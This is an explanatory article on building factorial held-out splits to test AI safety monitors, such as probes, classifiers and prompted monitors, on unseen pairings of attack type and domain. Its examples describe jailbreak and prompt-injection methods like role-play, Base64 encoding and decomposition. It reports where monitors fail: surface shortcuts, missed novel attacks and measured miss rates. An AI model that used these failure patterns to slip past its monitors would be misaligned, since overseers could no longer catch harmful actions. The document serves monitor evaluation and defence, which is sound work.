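# Factorial held-out splits for testing safety monitors on unseen combinations

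## What a safety monitor is and what a held-out test measures

A safety monitor is a classifier that reads an AI system's inputs, outputs or internal activations (the numbers a model computes while producing an answer) and flags harm, attacks or misbehaviour. Companies run monitors alongside large language models because the models' own training to refuse harmful requests is unreliable. Pramod, Oldfield and Bibi (2026), in *Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark*, call this training brittle and treat the monitor as a second, external layer of defence. A held-out test measures how a monitor performs on cases that its developers kept out of training. A factorial held-out split is one way to choose those cases. The tester labels every case by several properties, such as type of attack and subject, and withholds certain combinations from training while keeping each property in the training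 data in other combinations. This tests whether a monitor can catch a familiar attack in a familiar subject when the two never appeared together in training.

### Three kinds of monitor

A fine-tuned text classifier is a language model, often a small one, whose weights a developer has adjusted on labelled examples to score texts for harm. It takes only text as input. *PromptShield* (Jacob, Alzahrani and colleagues, 2025) presents one built to detect prompt injection, an attack in which someone hides instructions in material that an AI application will process. For example, a document given to a summarising tool might end with an order to skip the summary and do something else.

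An activation probe is a much smaller classifier, and it reads the activations of the model under watch instead of the text. The simplest version takes the activation vector x<sub>j</sub> at each of the n tokens (words or pieces of words) in a prompt, multiplies it by a learned weight vector w, and averages the results:

score = (1/n) Σ<sub>j</sub> w · x<sub>j</sub>

The monitored model already computes those vectors, so the probe adds almost no cost. In *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) report that their probes for Google's Gemini model cost less than a ten-thousandth as much as a language model doing the same job.

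A prompted monitor is a language model with written instructions about what to flag. One guards Claude Code, a programming agent from the AI company Anthropic. According to Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, this monitor reads the user's messages and the commands the agent wants to run. Anthropic removes the agent's own prose from the monitor's input so that the agent cannot argue the monitor into approving something. It also removes the files and web pages the agent has read, since an attacker may have planted text there. Anthropic has since made the system the default on its Pro, Max, Ultra and Team plans, according to *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*.

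Some monitors fall between a prompted monitor and a fine-tuned classifier. *How Useful Is Cross-Domain Generalization for Training LLM Monitors?* (Martin and Roger, 2026) describes fine-tuning one model on many classification tasks and giving each task its own prompt. Whether a developer fine-tuned the monitor matters for held-out tests. A developer who only wrote a prompt has no training set from which to withhold anything, and nobody outside the company that built the underlying model is likely to know which attacks its original training data contained.

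### How testers score a monitor

Most monitors produce a number for each case, and the operator picks a threshold above which the system blocks the request or calls a human. Two kinds of error follow. The false negative rate is the share of harmful cases that the monitor lets through, and recall is the share it catches. The false positive rate is the share of harmless cases it flags. Lowering one error usually raises the other. The Claude Code monitor works in two stages, and its quick first stage alone blocks 8.5% of harmless actions and misses 6.6% of dangerous ones. With a slower second look at whatever the first stage flagged, the false positive rate drops to 0.4% and the false negative rate climbs to 17%. (The dangerous actions were real ones from Anthropic's own staff sessions, but there were only 52 of them, so 17% means about nine misses.)

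AUC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, does not depend on a choice of threshold. It is the probability that the monitor scores a random harmful case above a random harmless one, so 0.5 is chance level and 1.0 is perfect ranking. It is good at exposing monitors that rely on the wrong information. Pramod and colleagues tested monitors on prompt injections where the harmful and harmless cases contained the same planted instructions, and the only difference was that the agent had refused to follow them in the harmless cases. Monitors that judged the agent's actions reached an AUC of 0.99, while those that judged the content of the conversation reached 0.52.

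A monitor with a high AUC can still be unusable. *The Entanglement Wall* (2026) tested activation probes that separated broad collections of harmful and harmless requests well. It then tested them on matched harmful and legitimate requests about the same topics, keeping the old threshold. The probe for one Llama model blocked 69 of 70 harmless requests. AUC can stay fairly high in such cases because harmful requests can score higher than their harmless counterparts even when nearly all requests on the topic score above the threshold.

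Attacks are also rare, so false alarms can far outnumber them even at a low false positive rate. A hypothetical service that handles a million requests a day, 100 of them attacks, would get about 10,000 false alarms daily at a false positive rate of 1% and about 1,000 at 0.1%. Testers therefore often fix the false positive rate first and report the recall at that rate. At 0.1%, Jacob and colleagues' detector caught 65.3% of injections, and PromptGuard, a prominent earlier detector, caught 9.4%. Testers must report the chosen rate with the result because practice varies. Pramod and colleagues allow up to 10%, and Martin and Roger use a version of AUC that covers only the range from 0.1% to 10%. Pramod and colleagues also reject F1, a common score that combines recall with the share of flags that are correct, because it changes with the proportion of attacks in the test set, and benchmarks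 contain a far higher proportion of attacks than real traffic does.

### Why the test data must be new, and new in what way

A classifier with enough parameters can score perfectly on its training cases by memorising them. That score doesn't measure how well it handles new requests, which is what an operator cares about. So developers fit the monitor on one part of their data, often use a second part to set the threshold, and keep a third for the final score. Kramár and colleagues made sure that no prompt appeared in more than one of the three parts.

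But "not the same prompt" is a weak standard of novelty. A test prompt may differ from a training prompt by a few words, or it may be a kind of attack that did not exist when training ended. Testers need a few terms from experimental design to describe how a test is novel. A factor is a property used to sort the cases, such as attack type, domain, format or monitored model. A level is one value of a factor. A cell is one combination of levels, one from each factor. The grid below has two factors with three levels each, so it has nine cells.

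| | Chemistry | Hacking | Fraud |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Role-play** | A character in a novel explains how to make a poison gas | A film hacker explains how to break into a hospital network | A fictional con man drafts a letter to a victim |
| **Encoding** | The gas request, written in Base64 code | The break-in request, in Base64 | The scam-letter request, in Base64 |
| **Decomposition** | The gas request, in small innocent-looking steps | The break-in request, in small steps | The scam-letter request, in small steps |

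Each cell should hold many cases, including harmless ones, such as a character in a novel who explains how soap is made. Otherwise a monitor could score well by flagging all fiction.

A tester can score the monitor on role-play attacks about fraud in four ways, each using the same test cell but different training data.

| Split | Cells in training | What is new to the monitor | Question the score answers |
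|---|---|---|---|
| Random split | All nine | Only the individual cases | How well does the monitor handle more of the same? |
| Combination holdout | Eight: all except role-play × fraud | The pairing of role-play with fraud | Can it handle a new pairing of a known attack and a known domain? |
| Level holdout | Six: no role-play at all | Role-play itself | Can it catch an attack type absent from training? |
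| Two levels withheld | Four: no role-play and no fraud | Role-play and fraud | Can it catch an unknown attack in an unknown domain? |

In the random split, the tester ignores the grid and assigns cases to the training and test sets at random, so role-play attacks about fraud appear in both. The monitor is then tested on a combination it was trained on.

The combination holdout removes that practice but keeps both parts of the combination in training. Role-play still appears with chemistry and hacking, and fraud still appears in encoded and decomposed form. Computer vision researchers have used the same design. Schott, von Kügelgen and colleagues (2021), in *Visual Representation Learning Does Not Generalize Strongly Within the Same Domain*, illustrate it with a model that trains on small hearts and large squares and is then tested on small squares and large hearts.

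A level holdout is the appropriate test when the concern is a technique nobody has invented yet. Its difficulty depends on how finely the tester divides the levels. *What Do Compliance Detectors Read?* (2026) describes two level holdouts. The first withholds a single dataset but keeps closely related ones in training, which helps the monitor considerably. The second is stricter and withholds the whole family of related datasets, and scores on it fell to around chance.

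Withholding two levels at once leaves four cells (role-play with chemistry, role-play with hacking, encoded fraud, decomposed fraud) out of both training and testing. They cannot go into training because each shares one level with the test cell, and they do not belong in the test because each has only one new level. Pahikkala, Airola and colleagues (2014), in *Toward more realistic drug–target interaction predictions*, faced the same problem in pharmacology, where the grid pairs drugs with the proteins they might bind to. They distinguished cases where the drug and protein are both familiar, where only one is new, and where both are new, and argued that the right choice depends on what a laboratory will use the predictions for.

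Random splits don't carry over from that field to monitors. A drug grid has a single measurement in each cell, so randomly withholding measurements withholds whole pairings. A monitor's grid has hundreds of cases per cell, so a random split leaves cases from every pairing in the training data.

An operator will presumably face all four situations, but the number of possible combinations makes new pairings more likely. Ten attack types, ten domains, five monitored models and four formats make 2,000 combinations. Schott and colleagues point out that this number grows exponentially with the number of factors. No developer can collect good examples of every combination, and an attacker needs only one that the developer skipped.

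### Shortcuts

A shortcut is a feature that predicts the label in the training data but isn't what makes a case harmful. An invented example shows how a shortcut arises and why a random split does not expose it.

Suppose a developer's attacks fill only five cells of the grid. Role-play and chemistry appear only together in the training data, so the monitor can't learn which of the two to respond to. The encoded attacks and the decomposed attacks each cover both hacking and fraud. The harmless cases are everyday requests about cooking, travel and office email. The monitor might learn to flag chemical vocabulary, encoded text, and any task that comes in small pieces. This rule classifies every training example correctly.

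The developer sets aside a random fifth of the data as a test set, including 200 role-play attacks. All 200 concern chemistry, like the ones in training, and the monitor catches every one. It flags no recipes or emails. Its recall is 100% and its AUC is 1.0.

A colleague tests the monitor on 200 role-play attacks about fraud. The training data included role-play and fraud, but never together, so this is a combination holdout. The monitor misses all 200 attacks, which mention no chemicals, use no code and are not split into parts.

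Finding this required filling in the missing cells first. A different split of the original data would not have been enough, because only one cell contained role-play. Holding out that cell would have removed role-play from the training data altogether and turned the test into a level holdout.

Real monitors do something similar. *False Sense of Security* (Wang, Wei and colleagues, 2025) trained activation probes to separate harmful prompts from ordinary instructions, then used a language model to rewrite the harmful prompts as harmless ones with the same grammar. "How to make a bomb" became "How to make a bread". The probes correctly classified only 8% to 37% of these rewrites as harmless. When the researchers paraphrased a set of the rewrites, accuracy rose to between 83% and 100%. The paper concludes that probes learn surface patterns rather than harmfulness. It seems safer to conclude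 only that these probes had few harmless examples in that style of phrasing to learn from, and that a different training set might have produced a better probe.

A monitor can also use the source of a case as a shortcut. Benchmarks often pool many datasets, some wholly malicious and some wholly benign. In *When Benchmarks Lie*, Fomin (2026) points out that a classifier can then do well under a random split by recognising the dataset, and that this advantage shrinks when the tester withholds a dataset entirely (for one model, AUC fell from 0.996 to 0.912). Stating the task in a prompt doesn't prevent a fine-tuned monitor from learning shortcuts either. Martin and Roger fine-tuned a model to detect harmful requests, then changed the question to whether the user was French. On conversations like those in training, the model still answered yes to the harmful ones.

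### What it means to generalize compositionally

If a monitor catches a new pairing of an attack and a domain because it has learned each separately, it shows what linguists and machine-learning researchers call compositional generalization. *State-of-the-art generalisation research in NLP* (2022) defines this as recombining elements learned earlier to handle new inputs made from them.

Mahajan, Pezeshki and colleagues (2024), in *Compositional Risk Minimization*, state precisely what sort of test calls for this ability. Write z for a combination of levels and x for a case. Two conditions must hold:

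- p(x | z) = q(x | z), where p describes the training data and q the test data. Cases within a given cell look the same in both; only the mix of cells changes.
- The test includes at least one combination that is absent from training, but every level in it appears somewhere in training.

The running example is a set of bird photographs. The training set contains waterbirds on water, landbirds on land and landbirds on water, and the test set adds waterbirds on land. The first condition is easy to overlook when testing monitors. If the role-play attacks about fraud were written by a different author in a different style, the test contains a new author as well as a new pairing.

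Learning the parts of an attack separately helps a model handle new combinations. *Correcting Flaws in Common Disentanglement Metrics* (2023) contrasts a model that learns two features jointly with one that learns them as independent factors. If the eight training cells in the combination holdout above contain equal numbers of attacks, role-play and fraud each appear in two cells, or 1/4 of the attacks. A model of the joint distribution gives role-play with fraud a probability of about zero, because the pair never occurred in training, but a model that learned the two separately gives it 1/4 × 1/4 = 1/16 and so treats the new attack as an ordinary combination of familiar features.

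A good score on the withheld cell is weaker evidence than it seems, though, because a monitor only labels each input "harmful" or "harmless". A monitor that flags every mention of fraud would catch all the role-play attacks about fraud, even if it could not recognise role-play. Harmless cases in the same cell expose this flaw. For example, a story in which a fictional detective explains how banks spot forged cheques also combines role-play with fraud. A monitor that handles both correctly should let the story through, while one that flags every mention of fraud would block it.

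## How to build a split that withholds combinations

Most of the work in withholding combinations comes before training a monitor, because few developers already have the data the holdout requires. The tester must know which cell each case belongs to, and every cell, including those withheld from training, must have enough harmful and harmless cases to give a usable score.

Take an invented test with four factors.

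| Factor | Levels |
|---|---|
| Attack type | Role-play, encoding, decomposition, persuasion |
| Monitored model | Model A, Model B, Model C |
| Domain | Chemistry, hacking, fraud, drugs |
| Format | Chat message, web page, code file |

These make 4 × 3 × 4 × 3 = 144 cells but only 73 pairs of levels: 12 for attack type and model, 16 for attack type and domain, 12 for attack type and format, 12 for model and domain, 9 for model and format, and 12 for domain and format. A fifth factor with four levels would raise the number of cells to 576 but the number of pairs only to 129, so pairs are much easier to track.

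### Choosing factors and filling the cells

A property works as a factor only if each case has exactly one level of it. Attack type often fails this test. *SoK* (Hong, Wu and colleagues, 2025), a survey of 272 papers on prompt attacks and defences, allows an attack method to have several labels because many methods combine tricks. A role-play story with an encoded request inside belongs to two rows of the grid. The tester can leave such cases out or replace attack type with separate yes-or-no factors for role-play and encoding.

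Withholding one level of a yes-or-no factor removes a lot of data. Camposampiero, Barbiero and colleagues (2025), in *Scalable Evaluation and Neural Models for Compositional Generalization*, built splits for six image datasets and left object size out of one of them for this reason. They also dropped properties with ambiguous labels, such as a shape's orientation.

The monitored model is a sensible factor for a monitor that reads the model's answers or actions. It matters little for a monitor that reads only user prompts, unless attackers tailor their prompts to each model. An activation probe usually can't be moved from one model to another, so a tester would drop this factor and build a separate 48-cell grid for each model.

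Each cell also needs harmless cases, such as encoded recipes or role-play about chemistry lessons, and the tester should withhold them together with the harmful ones. If the tester withholds only the harmful role-play cases about fraud, the monitor trains on data in which role-play about fraud is always harmless. A poor score on the withheld attacks would then partly reflect this bias in the training data.

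The harm label needs as much care as the factor labels because it can change with what the judge is given. Hong and colleagues ran one automated judge twice on the same saved answers. It marked 83% to 94% of them as harmful when given the attack prompt as context, depending on which model had helped write the attacks, and 3% to 18% when given the original plain request. If a tester uses different judging instructions for different cells, the difference in labels can look like a failure to generalize.

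### Choosing which cells to withhold

Every level of each factor must stay in training, preferably paired with several levels of the other factors. For two factors, this can be done with a Latin square, a grid in which each number occurs once in every row and once in every column. The numbers below give the fold (the round of training and testing) in which the tester withholds each pairing of attack type and domain.

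| | Chemistry | Hacking | Fraud | Drugs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Role-play** | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
| **Encoding** | 2 | 3 | 4 | 1 |
| **Decomposition** | 3 | 4 | 1 | 2 |
| **Persuasion** | 4 | 1 | 2 | 3 |

In fold 1, the tester withholds role-play about chemistry, encoded requests about drugs, decomposed requests about fraud, and persuasion about hacking, for all three models and all three formats. That removes 4 × 9 = 36 cells and leaves 108 for training. In the training cells, each attack type still appears with three domains, and each domain with three attack types. The tester trains a new monitor for each fold. After four folds, each of the 144 cells has been used to test a monitor that was not trained on that cell's pairing of attack and domain. The average score across folds describes the training method rather than any single monitor, because each monitor is tested on only a quarter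 of the cells.

Other fields have already used this kind of rotation. *Oxytrees* (2025), a paper on predicting links between two sets of objects, divides each set into folds, so every round includes tests on new pairings of familiar objects and on new objects. A tester with enough data could do the same and test one trained monitor on both a combination holdout and a level holdout.

Latin squares fail when both factors have only two levels. Suppose the attack types are role-play and encoding, and the domains are chemistry and fraud. Withholding role-play with chemistry and encoding with fraud leaves only role-play with fraud and encoding with chemistry. Attack type and domain then always change together in training, so the monitor can't learn which one matters. With a two-by-two grid, the tester should withhold one cell at a time.

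Withholding a pair is a harder test than withholding a three-way combination whose pairs all remain in training. To withhold only role-play about chemistry on Model A, the tester keeps role-play about chemistry on Models B and C, role-play about other domains on Model A, and other attacks about chemistry on Model A. A rule extends the Latin square to do this across the grid. The tester numbers the levels of each factor from 0, adds the numbers for the chosen factors, and divides by 4, and the remainder gives the fold. Each version of the rule withholds 36 cells per fold, so the amount of training data stays the same.

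| Factors in the sum | Cells withheld per fold | Pairs missing from training (of 73) | Three-way combinations missing (of 168) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attack, domain | 36 | 4 | 24 |
| Attack, domain, model | 36 | 0 | 12 |
| All four | 36 | 0 | 0 |

A monitor could pass the tests in the lower two rows without learning role-play and chemistry separately. It could learn "role-play about chemistry" as one unit in training and recognise it with another model or format.

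Camposampiero and colleagues measured how much this choice matters. Their procedure removes from training every case that has reserved values on at least c + 1 factors, where c is a setting. Suppose the factors are size, shape and colour, and the reserved values are small, cube and blue. With c = 2, only small blue cubes are missing from training. With c = 1, all small cubes, small blue objects and blue cubes are missing, so a small blue cube in the test shares at most one of its three properties with any training image. Across more than 5,000 trained models, accuracy usually rose with c. On two of the datasets, most models scored close to 100% when every pair was in training but scored poorly when pairs were missing. They held the number of training images and combinations fixed, so a smaller training set does not explain the drop.

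The c = 1 test is stricter than the Latin square, which leaves each test case with a training case that differs only in domain. It also needs just one training run, whereas the one-pair method, which withholds pairs for two factors at a time, needs a run for every two factors. But the c = 1 test withheld about 40% of the images, compared with 10% for the one-pair method, and accuracy was 11.6% lower on average. Anyone comparing two combination holdouts therefore needs to know which combinations each one withheld and how much training data that removed.

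### Keeping related cases on one side

The neatest way to fill the grid is to take a set of plain harmful questions, called seed requests, and put each one through every attack type, model and format. But this spreads near-copies of a request over many cells, so a monitor that trained on an encoded request for a scam letter may recognise the same request inside a role-play story. The tester should therefore divide the seeds into training and test sets before withholding any cells. If each domain has 40 training seeds and 10 test seeds, the harmful cases in one fold fall into four groups.

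| | 108 cells in training | 36 withheld cells |
|---|---|---|
| **40 training seeds per domain** | 4,320 cases: train the monitor | 1,440 cases: set aside |
| **10 test seeds per domain** | 1,080 cases: comparison test | 360 cases: main test |

The cases set aside use seed requests that appear in training, but place them in combinations that don't. They can be used to check for leakage, because a monitor that does much better on them than on the main test is probably recognising requests it saw in training. The harmless cases need to be split the same way.

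The main test has only ten harmful cases in each withheld cell, so one miss changes a cell's recall by ten percentage points. Pooling the nine cells of one attack-domain pairing gives 90 cases, but they come from only ten seeds, so they provide less information than 90 independent cases would.

Templates cause the same problem. If every role-play attack opens with the same paragraph, the monitor can memorise that paragraph from the hacking cases and recognise it in the chemistry cases. For prompt injection, the documents that carry the hidden instructions also need to stay on one side of the split. Researchers have found leakage in a benchmark for deepfake detectors, but shared sources don't always inflate a score. In *What Do Compliance Detectors Read?*, 68% of the test cases shared a source rule with the training data, and the AUC was about 0.96 with or without them. Filtering out overlapping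 cases afterwards can leave little to test, and in one of that study's domains it left 31 of 200 cases.

The tester should also choose the threshold and the training settings without using the withheld cells. *Measuring Compositional Generalization* (Keysers, Schärli and colleagues, 2019) recommends tuning on a random split of the data if the aim is to measure how a model handles an unknown test distribution. Tuning on cases that resemble the test set leaks information about that set into the settings.

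### Atom and compound divergence

Real datasets rarely fill a grid evenly, and a tester may have to choose among several imperfect splits. Keysers and colleagues proposed two numbers for comparing them. They worked with questions that a program had assembled from grammar rules, and called the individual rules atoms and the combinations of rules compounds. On a monitor's grid, the atoms are levels and the compounds can be pairs of levels. Both numbers use the Chernoff coefficient, a measure of overlap between two distributions:

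C<sub>α</sub>(P, Q) = Σ<sub>k</sub> p<sub>k</sub><sup>α</sup> q<sub>k</sub><sup>1−α</sup>

Here p<sub>k</sub> is the share of atom or compound k in the training set and q<sub>k</sub> is its share in the test set. Divergence is one minus this coefficient, so it runs from 0 for identical distributions to 1 for distributions that don't overlap.

For atoms α is 0.5, so any difference between an atom's shares of the training and test sets counts substantially. For compounds α is 0.1, so the result depends mostly on whether a compound occurs in training at all. A compound that is a tenth as common in training as in the test still contributes 79% of the overlap it would contribute if its shares matched, compared with 32% if α were 0.5. A compound absent from training contributes nothing at either value.

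A good split has high compound divergence and an atom divergence of no more than 0.02. In fold 1 of the Latin square, every level is equally common in training and test (assuming equal numbers of cases per cell), so atom divergence is 0. Each case contains six pairs of levels, one for each pair of factors. Five of these have the same distribution in training and test, and the attack-domain pairs have no overlap, so the coefficient is 5/6 and compound divergence is 1/6, or about 0.17. The three-way holdout has a compound divergence below 0.01. If the tester counts whole cells as compounds instead, both splits score 1, so a divergence figure means little unless the tester states what counted as a compound.

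Keysers and colleagues used a greedy algorithm to build splits for irregular data. It starts with empty training and test sets and adds one case at a time, choosing each to keep both divergences near their targets. It sometimes removes a case to escape a dead end. On their dataset of about 239,000 questions, the algorithm produced splits with compound divergences of about 0.7. A split that kept every test question's sentence pattern out of training reached only 0.005, even though it looks like a test of new combinations. Accuracy fell as compound divergence rose, from above 95% on random splits to below 20% on the most divergent ones.

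High compound divergence does not always make a test hard, though. In *Type Diversity Enables Transformers to Generalise Compositionally*, Moisio, Creutz and Kurimo (2026) kept the test set fixed and added new words and sentence structures to the training data. Compound divergence rose because the training set now contained many combinations that the test set lacked. Accuracy rose with it (correlations between 0.89 and 0.96) because the models had more varied examples to learn from. Moisio and colleagues conclude that compound divergence is too vague for general use. Their result rules out using it to rank splits whose training sets differ in variety. For example, a developer who adds 30 attack types to a monitor's training data will probably raise the divergence and improve the monitor. The result does not overturn the earlier finding under its own conditions, because Keysers and colleagues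 had capped atom divergence, which rose in these experiments.

A combination can also be new in form but familiar in effect. In *Evaluating Compositional Generalization in Transformers*, Pruthi, D'Amour and colleagues (2026) trained small language models to apply sequences of functions, such as sorting letters and then picking out the vowels. Models trained only on final answers handled new sequences mainly when those sequences produced the same result as one in training. Accuracy fell to near zero when the researchers removed that overlap. Similarly, a pairing of Base64 encoding with fraud is new only in form to a monitor that already flags all Base64 code.

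Pruthi and colleagues also measured how much the positions and neighbours of each function shifted between training and test, and found that accuracy fell steadily as the shift grew. Their measure, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, becomes infinite when a test pair never occurs in training, so it suits splits that make some pairs rare better than splits that remove them entirely.

### Combinatorial coverage

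Software testers have a simpler way of counting combinations. They found that interactions among a few components cause nearly all software failures, and so they check that every small combination of settings occurs in at least one test. Cody, Lanus and colleagues (2022), in *Systematic Training and Testing for Machine Learning Using Combinatorial Interaction Testing*, applied the idea to training data. The t-way coverage of a dataset is the share of all valid combinations of t levels, each from a different factor, that occur in it at least once. The set-difference form compares two datasets:

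new share = (t-way combinations in the test set but not in training) / (t-way combinations in the test set)

A toy dataset with three two-level factors shows the calculation.

| Set | Attack type | Domain | Format |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training | Role-play | Hacking | Chat |
| Training | Encoding | Fraud | Chat |
| Training | Encoding | Hacking | Web page |
| Training | Role-play | Hacking | Web page |
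| Test | Role-play | Fraud | Chat |
| Test | Encoding | Fraud | Web page |

The training set contains ten of the twelve possible pairs, so its two-way coverage is 10/12, or 0.83. The two missing pairs are role-play with fraud and fraud with web page. The test set contains six pairs, including those two, so the new share is 2/6, or 0.33. For single levels the new share is 0, and for three-way combinations it is 1.

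The single-level figure is worth checking first because if a test case used a new attack type, every pair containing that type would also count as new. The two-way figure would then mix a level holdout with a combination holdout.

Cody and colleagues tried the measure on handwritten digits, training a network on 9,000 upright images and testing it on rotated ones. Each image had four factors: which digit it was, whether the digit had a closed loop, how dense the ink was, and a region on a map of image appearance. They made the map with an autoencoder, a network that compresses images into a few numbers, and divided it into 25 squares. They called an image uncovered if at least one of its six pairs of factor values was absent from the upright images.

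| Rotation | Uncovered images (of 10,000) | Accuracy on covered images | Accuracy on uncovered images |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15° | 161 | 0.96 | 0.81 |
| 30° | 375 | 0.76 | 0.51 |
| 45° | 1,683 | 0.49 | 0.18 |

The measure clearly picked out images that the network would get wrong, but it is less clear that new combinations caused the errors. Some uncovered images may lie in regions where no upright image falls, which would make them cases of a new level rather than a new combination. The two groups were also not matched for difficulty.

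Coverage worked less well as a score for a whole test set. The share of test pairs that were new to the network stayed between 0.05 and 0.10 at every rotation, while overall accuracy dropped from 0.95 at 15° to 0.17 at 90°. The share of training pairs missing from the test set did track the errors, climbing from 0.04 to 0.28. A tester would do better to use coverage to sort individual cases than to rate a whole test set.

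Even the reverse figure worked only because of the map. In initial experiments without the map as a factor, the researchers found no correlation between coverage and error. Rotating a digit does not change which digit it is and barely changes its loop or ink density, so the other three factors could not capture the rotation. The map alone was not enough, though. When the researchers counted every image in a region as uncovered if any image there was uncovered, the accuracy gap at 45° shrank from 31 percentage points to 16.

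A monitor's grid can also omit a factor that matters. Suppose a tester records attack type and domain, but all the training attacks are in English and half the test attacks are in Swahili. The coverage figures may not show this difference, and the monitor may fail on the Swahili attacks. The tester therefore has to choose factors likely to change the monitor's errors. One check is to train a monitor on a random split and compare its error rates across the levels of each candidate factor, but this will miss properties that never vary in the data.

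Software can also derive factors from the data, as the autoencoder did. *Metric Learning Improves the Ability of Combinatorial Coverage Metrics to Anticipate Classification* (Cody and Freeman, 2023) compared original features with learned ones on six datasets, for combinations of two, three and four levels. Learned features separated correct from incorrect predictions better in 10 of the 18 comparisons and worse in three, all on a dataset about rice grains. Results depended heavily on the dataset. Learned factors have no names, which limits their use in building a split, because a writer asked for 50 harmless cases from "region 17" wouldn't know what to write. They seem more useful for checking whether a split based on named factors has missed something.

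### What labels public attack collections carry

JailbreakDB, a public dataset from Hong and colleagues, is large but lacks the labels needed for a full grid. It contains 445,752 jailbreak prompts (attempts to get around a model's safety rules) from 48 sources and about 1.1 million harmless prompts from 14. Its five columns give the system prompt, the user prompt, whether the case is a jailbreak, its source, and whether it uses an evasion tactic. The tactic column contains only 0 or 1, so it does not distinguish role-play from encoding. No column gives the domain or the monitored model. A tester could withhold whole sources, which is a level holdout, but would have to label hundreds of thousands of prompts before withholding combinations.

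The smaller dataset, PromptSecurity-Eval, is much closer to what this kind of split needs. It records the target model, attack method and defence for each of 166,200 answers to harmful requests. Sixteen attacks ran on all 11 models, so the answers given with no defence active form a complete grid of 176 cells with 100 requests in each. Four more attacks need access to a model's internals and could run on only five models. Many answers are refusals, so the data contains both harmful and harmless cases for a monitor that reads answers, though in very uneven proportions.

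A monitor that reads prompts would not. The dataset's 25,800 records for harmless requests come from running 300 ordinary prompts once on each of 86 model-defence pairings, with no attack applied. The published fields also don't include domain. Labelling 100 harmful requests by domain would take an afternoon, but the tester would still have to write harmless requests on the same subjects and put them through the same 16 attacks.

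## Separating the effect of novelty from the difficulty of the case

Suppose a monitor trains without any role-play attacks about fraud and then catches 60% of them. It may have missed the rest because the combination was new, or because these attacks are hard to spot. A fictional con man's letter can read much like a letter in any other novel, so even a monitor that trained on hundreds of them might still miss many. Comparing the 60% with the monitor's recall on other cells can't separate the two explanations, since the other cells may be easier.

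*WILDS* (2020), a benchmark of ten datasets for testing models on new kinds of data, gives the example of a model that counts heads of wheat in photographs. The model may do worse on a new region because wheat grows more densely there, and crowded heads are hard to tell apart even for a model trained on that region. *WILDS* also describes models trained to predict whether a pedestrian stopped by New York police on suspicion of having a weapon actually had one. Performance differed widely between racial groups and between locations, even when the researchers trained models specifically on the groups with the worst results, so novelty explained none of the difference. They suspect that the data for those groups is noisier, possibly because of biased policing.

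### Two monitors trained on equal amounts of data

To separate the effect of novelty from the difficulty of the case, researchers can train two monitors of the same design on the same number of cases and give both the same test. One training set includes cases from the cell in question. The other replaces them with more cases from the remaining cells, keeping the share of harmful cases the same. The recall figures below are invented.

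| | Recall on role-play × fraud | Recall on the other cells |
|---|---|---|
| **Trained with the cell** | .90 | .93 |
| **Trained without the cell** | .60 | .92 |

The naive gap compares the two numbers in the bottom row: .92 − .60 = .32. But the monitor that trained on the cell also does .03 worse there than elsewhere, and that part is difficulty. The rest is the combination gap. With R for recall:

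combination gap = [R<sub>without</sub>(other) − R<sub>without</sub>(cell)] − [R<sub>with</sub>(other) − R<sub>with</sub>(cell)]

= (.92 − .60) − (.93 − .90) = .29

If the monitor trained with the cell included had caught only 65% of the cell's attacks, difficulty would account for 28 percentage points of the naive gap, and the combination gap would be 4 points.

*WILDS* uses the same kind of control where the data allows it, moving some of the test data into training while keeping the training set about the same size. For satellite photographs, accuracy in the worst region was 48.6% with this control and 32.3% without it. Most of the errors in that region were therefore not due to novelty, though novelty did lower accuracy by about 16 points.

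Another possible control is a monitor trained only on the kind of data in the test. *What Do Compliance Detectors Read?* reports results from such a control for an activation probe, alongside a level holdout that withheld one dataset at a time. When the dataset was new to the probe, its AUC was .69 on Aegis 2.0 and .71 on OpenAI's moderation set, both safety datasets. Probes fitted to each dataset reached .78 and .90, so novelty seems to have lowered the AUC about twice as much on the second. The comparison isn't exact, because the probe that had to generalize used labelled pairs from ten other datasets.

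In *Beyond AUROC*, Tehabsim, Al-Housani and colleagues (2026) ran a more closely matched comparison on MTK, a jailbreak detector that compares a prompt's activations with those of 1,600 stored reference prompts. They replaced 200 of the harmful references with either ordinary harmful prompts, as a control, or examples of SAA, an attack that wraps a request in a template and adds a string of characters that helps it get past the model's refusals. Each time, they reset the threshold to flag 5% of harmless prompts. This is a level holdout because the control references contained no SAA examples.

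| Monitored model | SAA recall without SAA references | SAA recall with them | Recall on 11 other attacks without | Recall on 11 other attacks with |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2 | .000 | .706 | .555 | .564 |
| Llama-3 | .002 | 1.000 | .789 | .727 |
| Vicuna | .009 | 1.000 | .559 | .492 |
| Mistral | .357 | .324 | .417 | .095 |

On the first three models, the detector clearly could catch SAA, and it failed because SAA was missing from its references. The Mistral row shows a weakness in the formula. The result there is (.417 − .357) − (.095 − .324) = .29, the same as in the invented example, even though the SAA references did not help the detector catch SAA. The whole .29 comes from lower recall on other attacks when those references were included. A tester should therefore publish all four recalls and look first at the direct difference on the withheld cell, which is .30 in the invented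 example and −.03 on Mistral.

### Finding which part of the combination causes the failure

A large combination gap means that training on role-play in other domains and on fraud with other attack types was not enough for the monitor to handle the two together. A small gap doesn't show which of the two kinds of training the monitor relied on. The tester can find this out by keeping the same test cell and training more monitors on fewer cells of the grid. With three attack types and three domains, a training set of 1,800 cases would contain 200 from each of the nine cells when nothing is withheld, 225 from each of eight cells in the combination holdout, 300 from each of six in a level holdout, and 450 from each of four when both levels are withheld.

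The invented recalls below, all on role-play attacks about fraud, show four results such a test could produce.

| Withheld from training | Monitor A | Monitor B | Monitor C | Monitor D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | .90 | .90 | .90 | .90 |
| Only the pairing | .60 | .88 | .88 | .89 |
| All role-play | .58 | .50 | .86 | .85 |
| All fraud | .59 | .86 | .51 | .84 |
| All role-play and all fraud | .57 | .48 | .49 | .50 |

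Monitor A loses nearly all its performance when the pairing of role-play and fraud is removed from its training data, and training on other examples of role-play and fraud barely helps. Monitor B handles the new pairing if its training data includes role-play in some other domain, so it is weak against new attack types. Monitor C is similarly weak in new domains. Monitor D fails only when both the attack type and the domain are new.

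A tester who ran only the bottom row would see about the same recall for all four monitors and would not know that they need different remedies. More examples of the pairing would help monitor A, while monitor B needs a wider range of attack types. A pattern similar to monitor D's occurs in real data. *WILDS* found that accuracy on the satellite photographs differed between regions only when the test images also came from later years than the training images.

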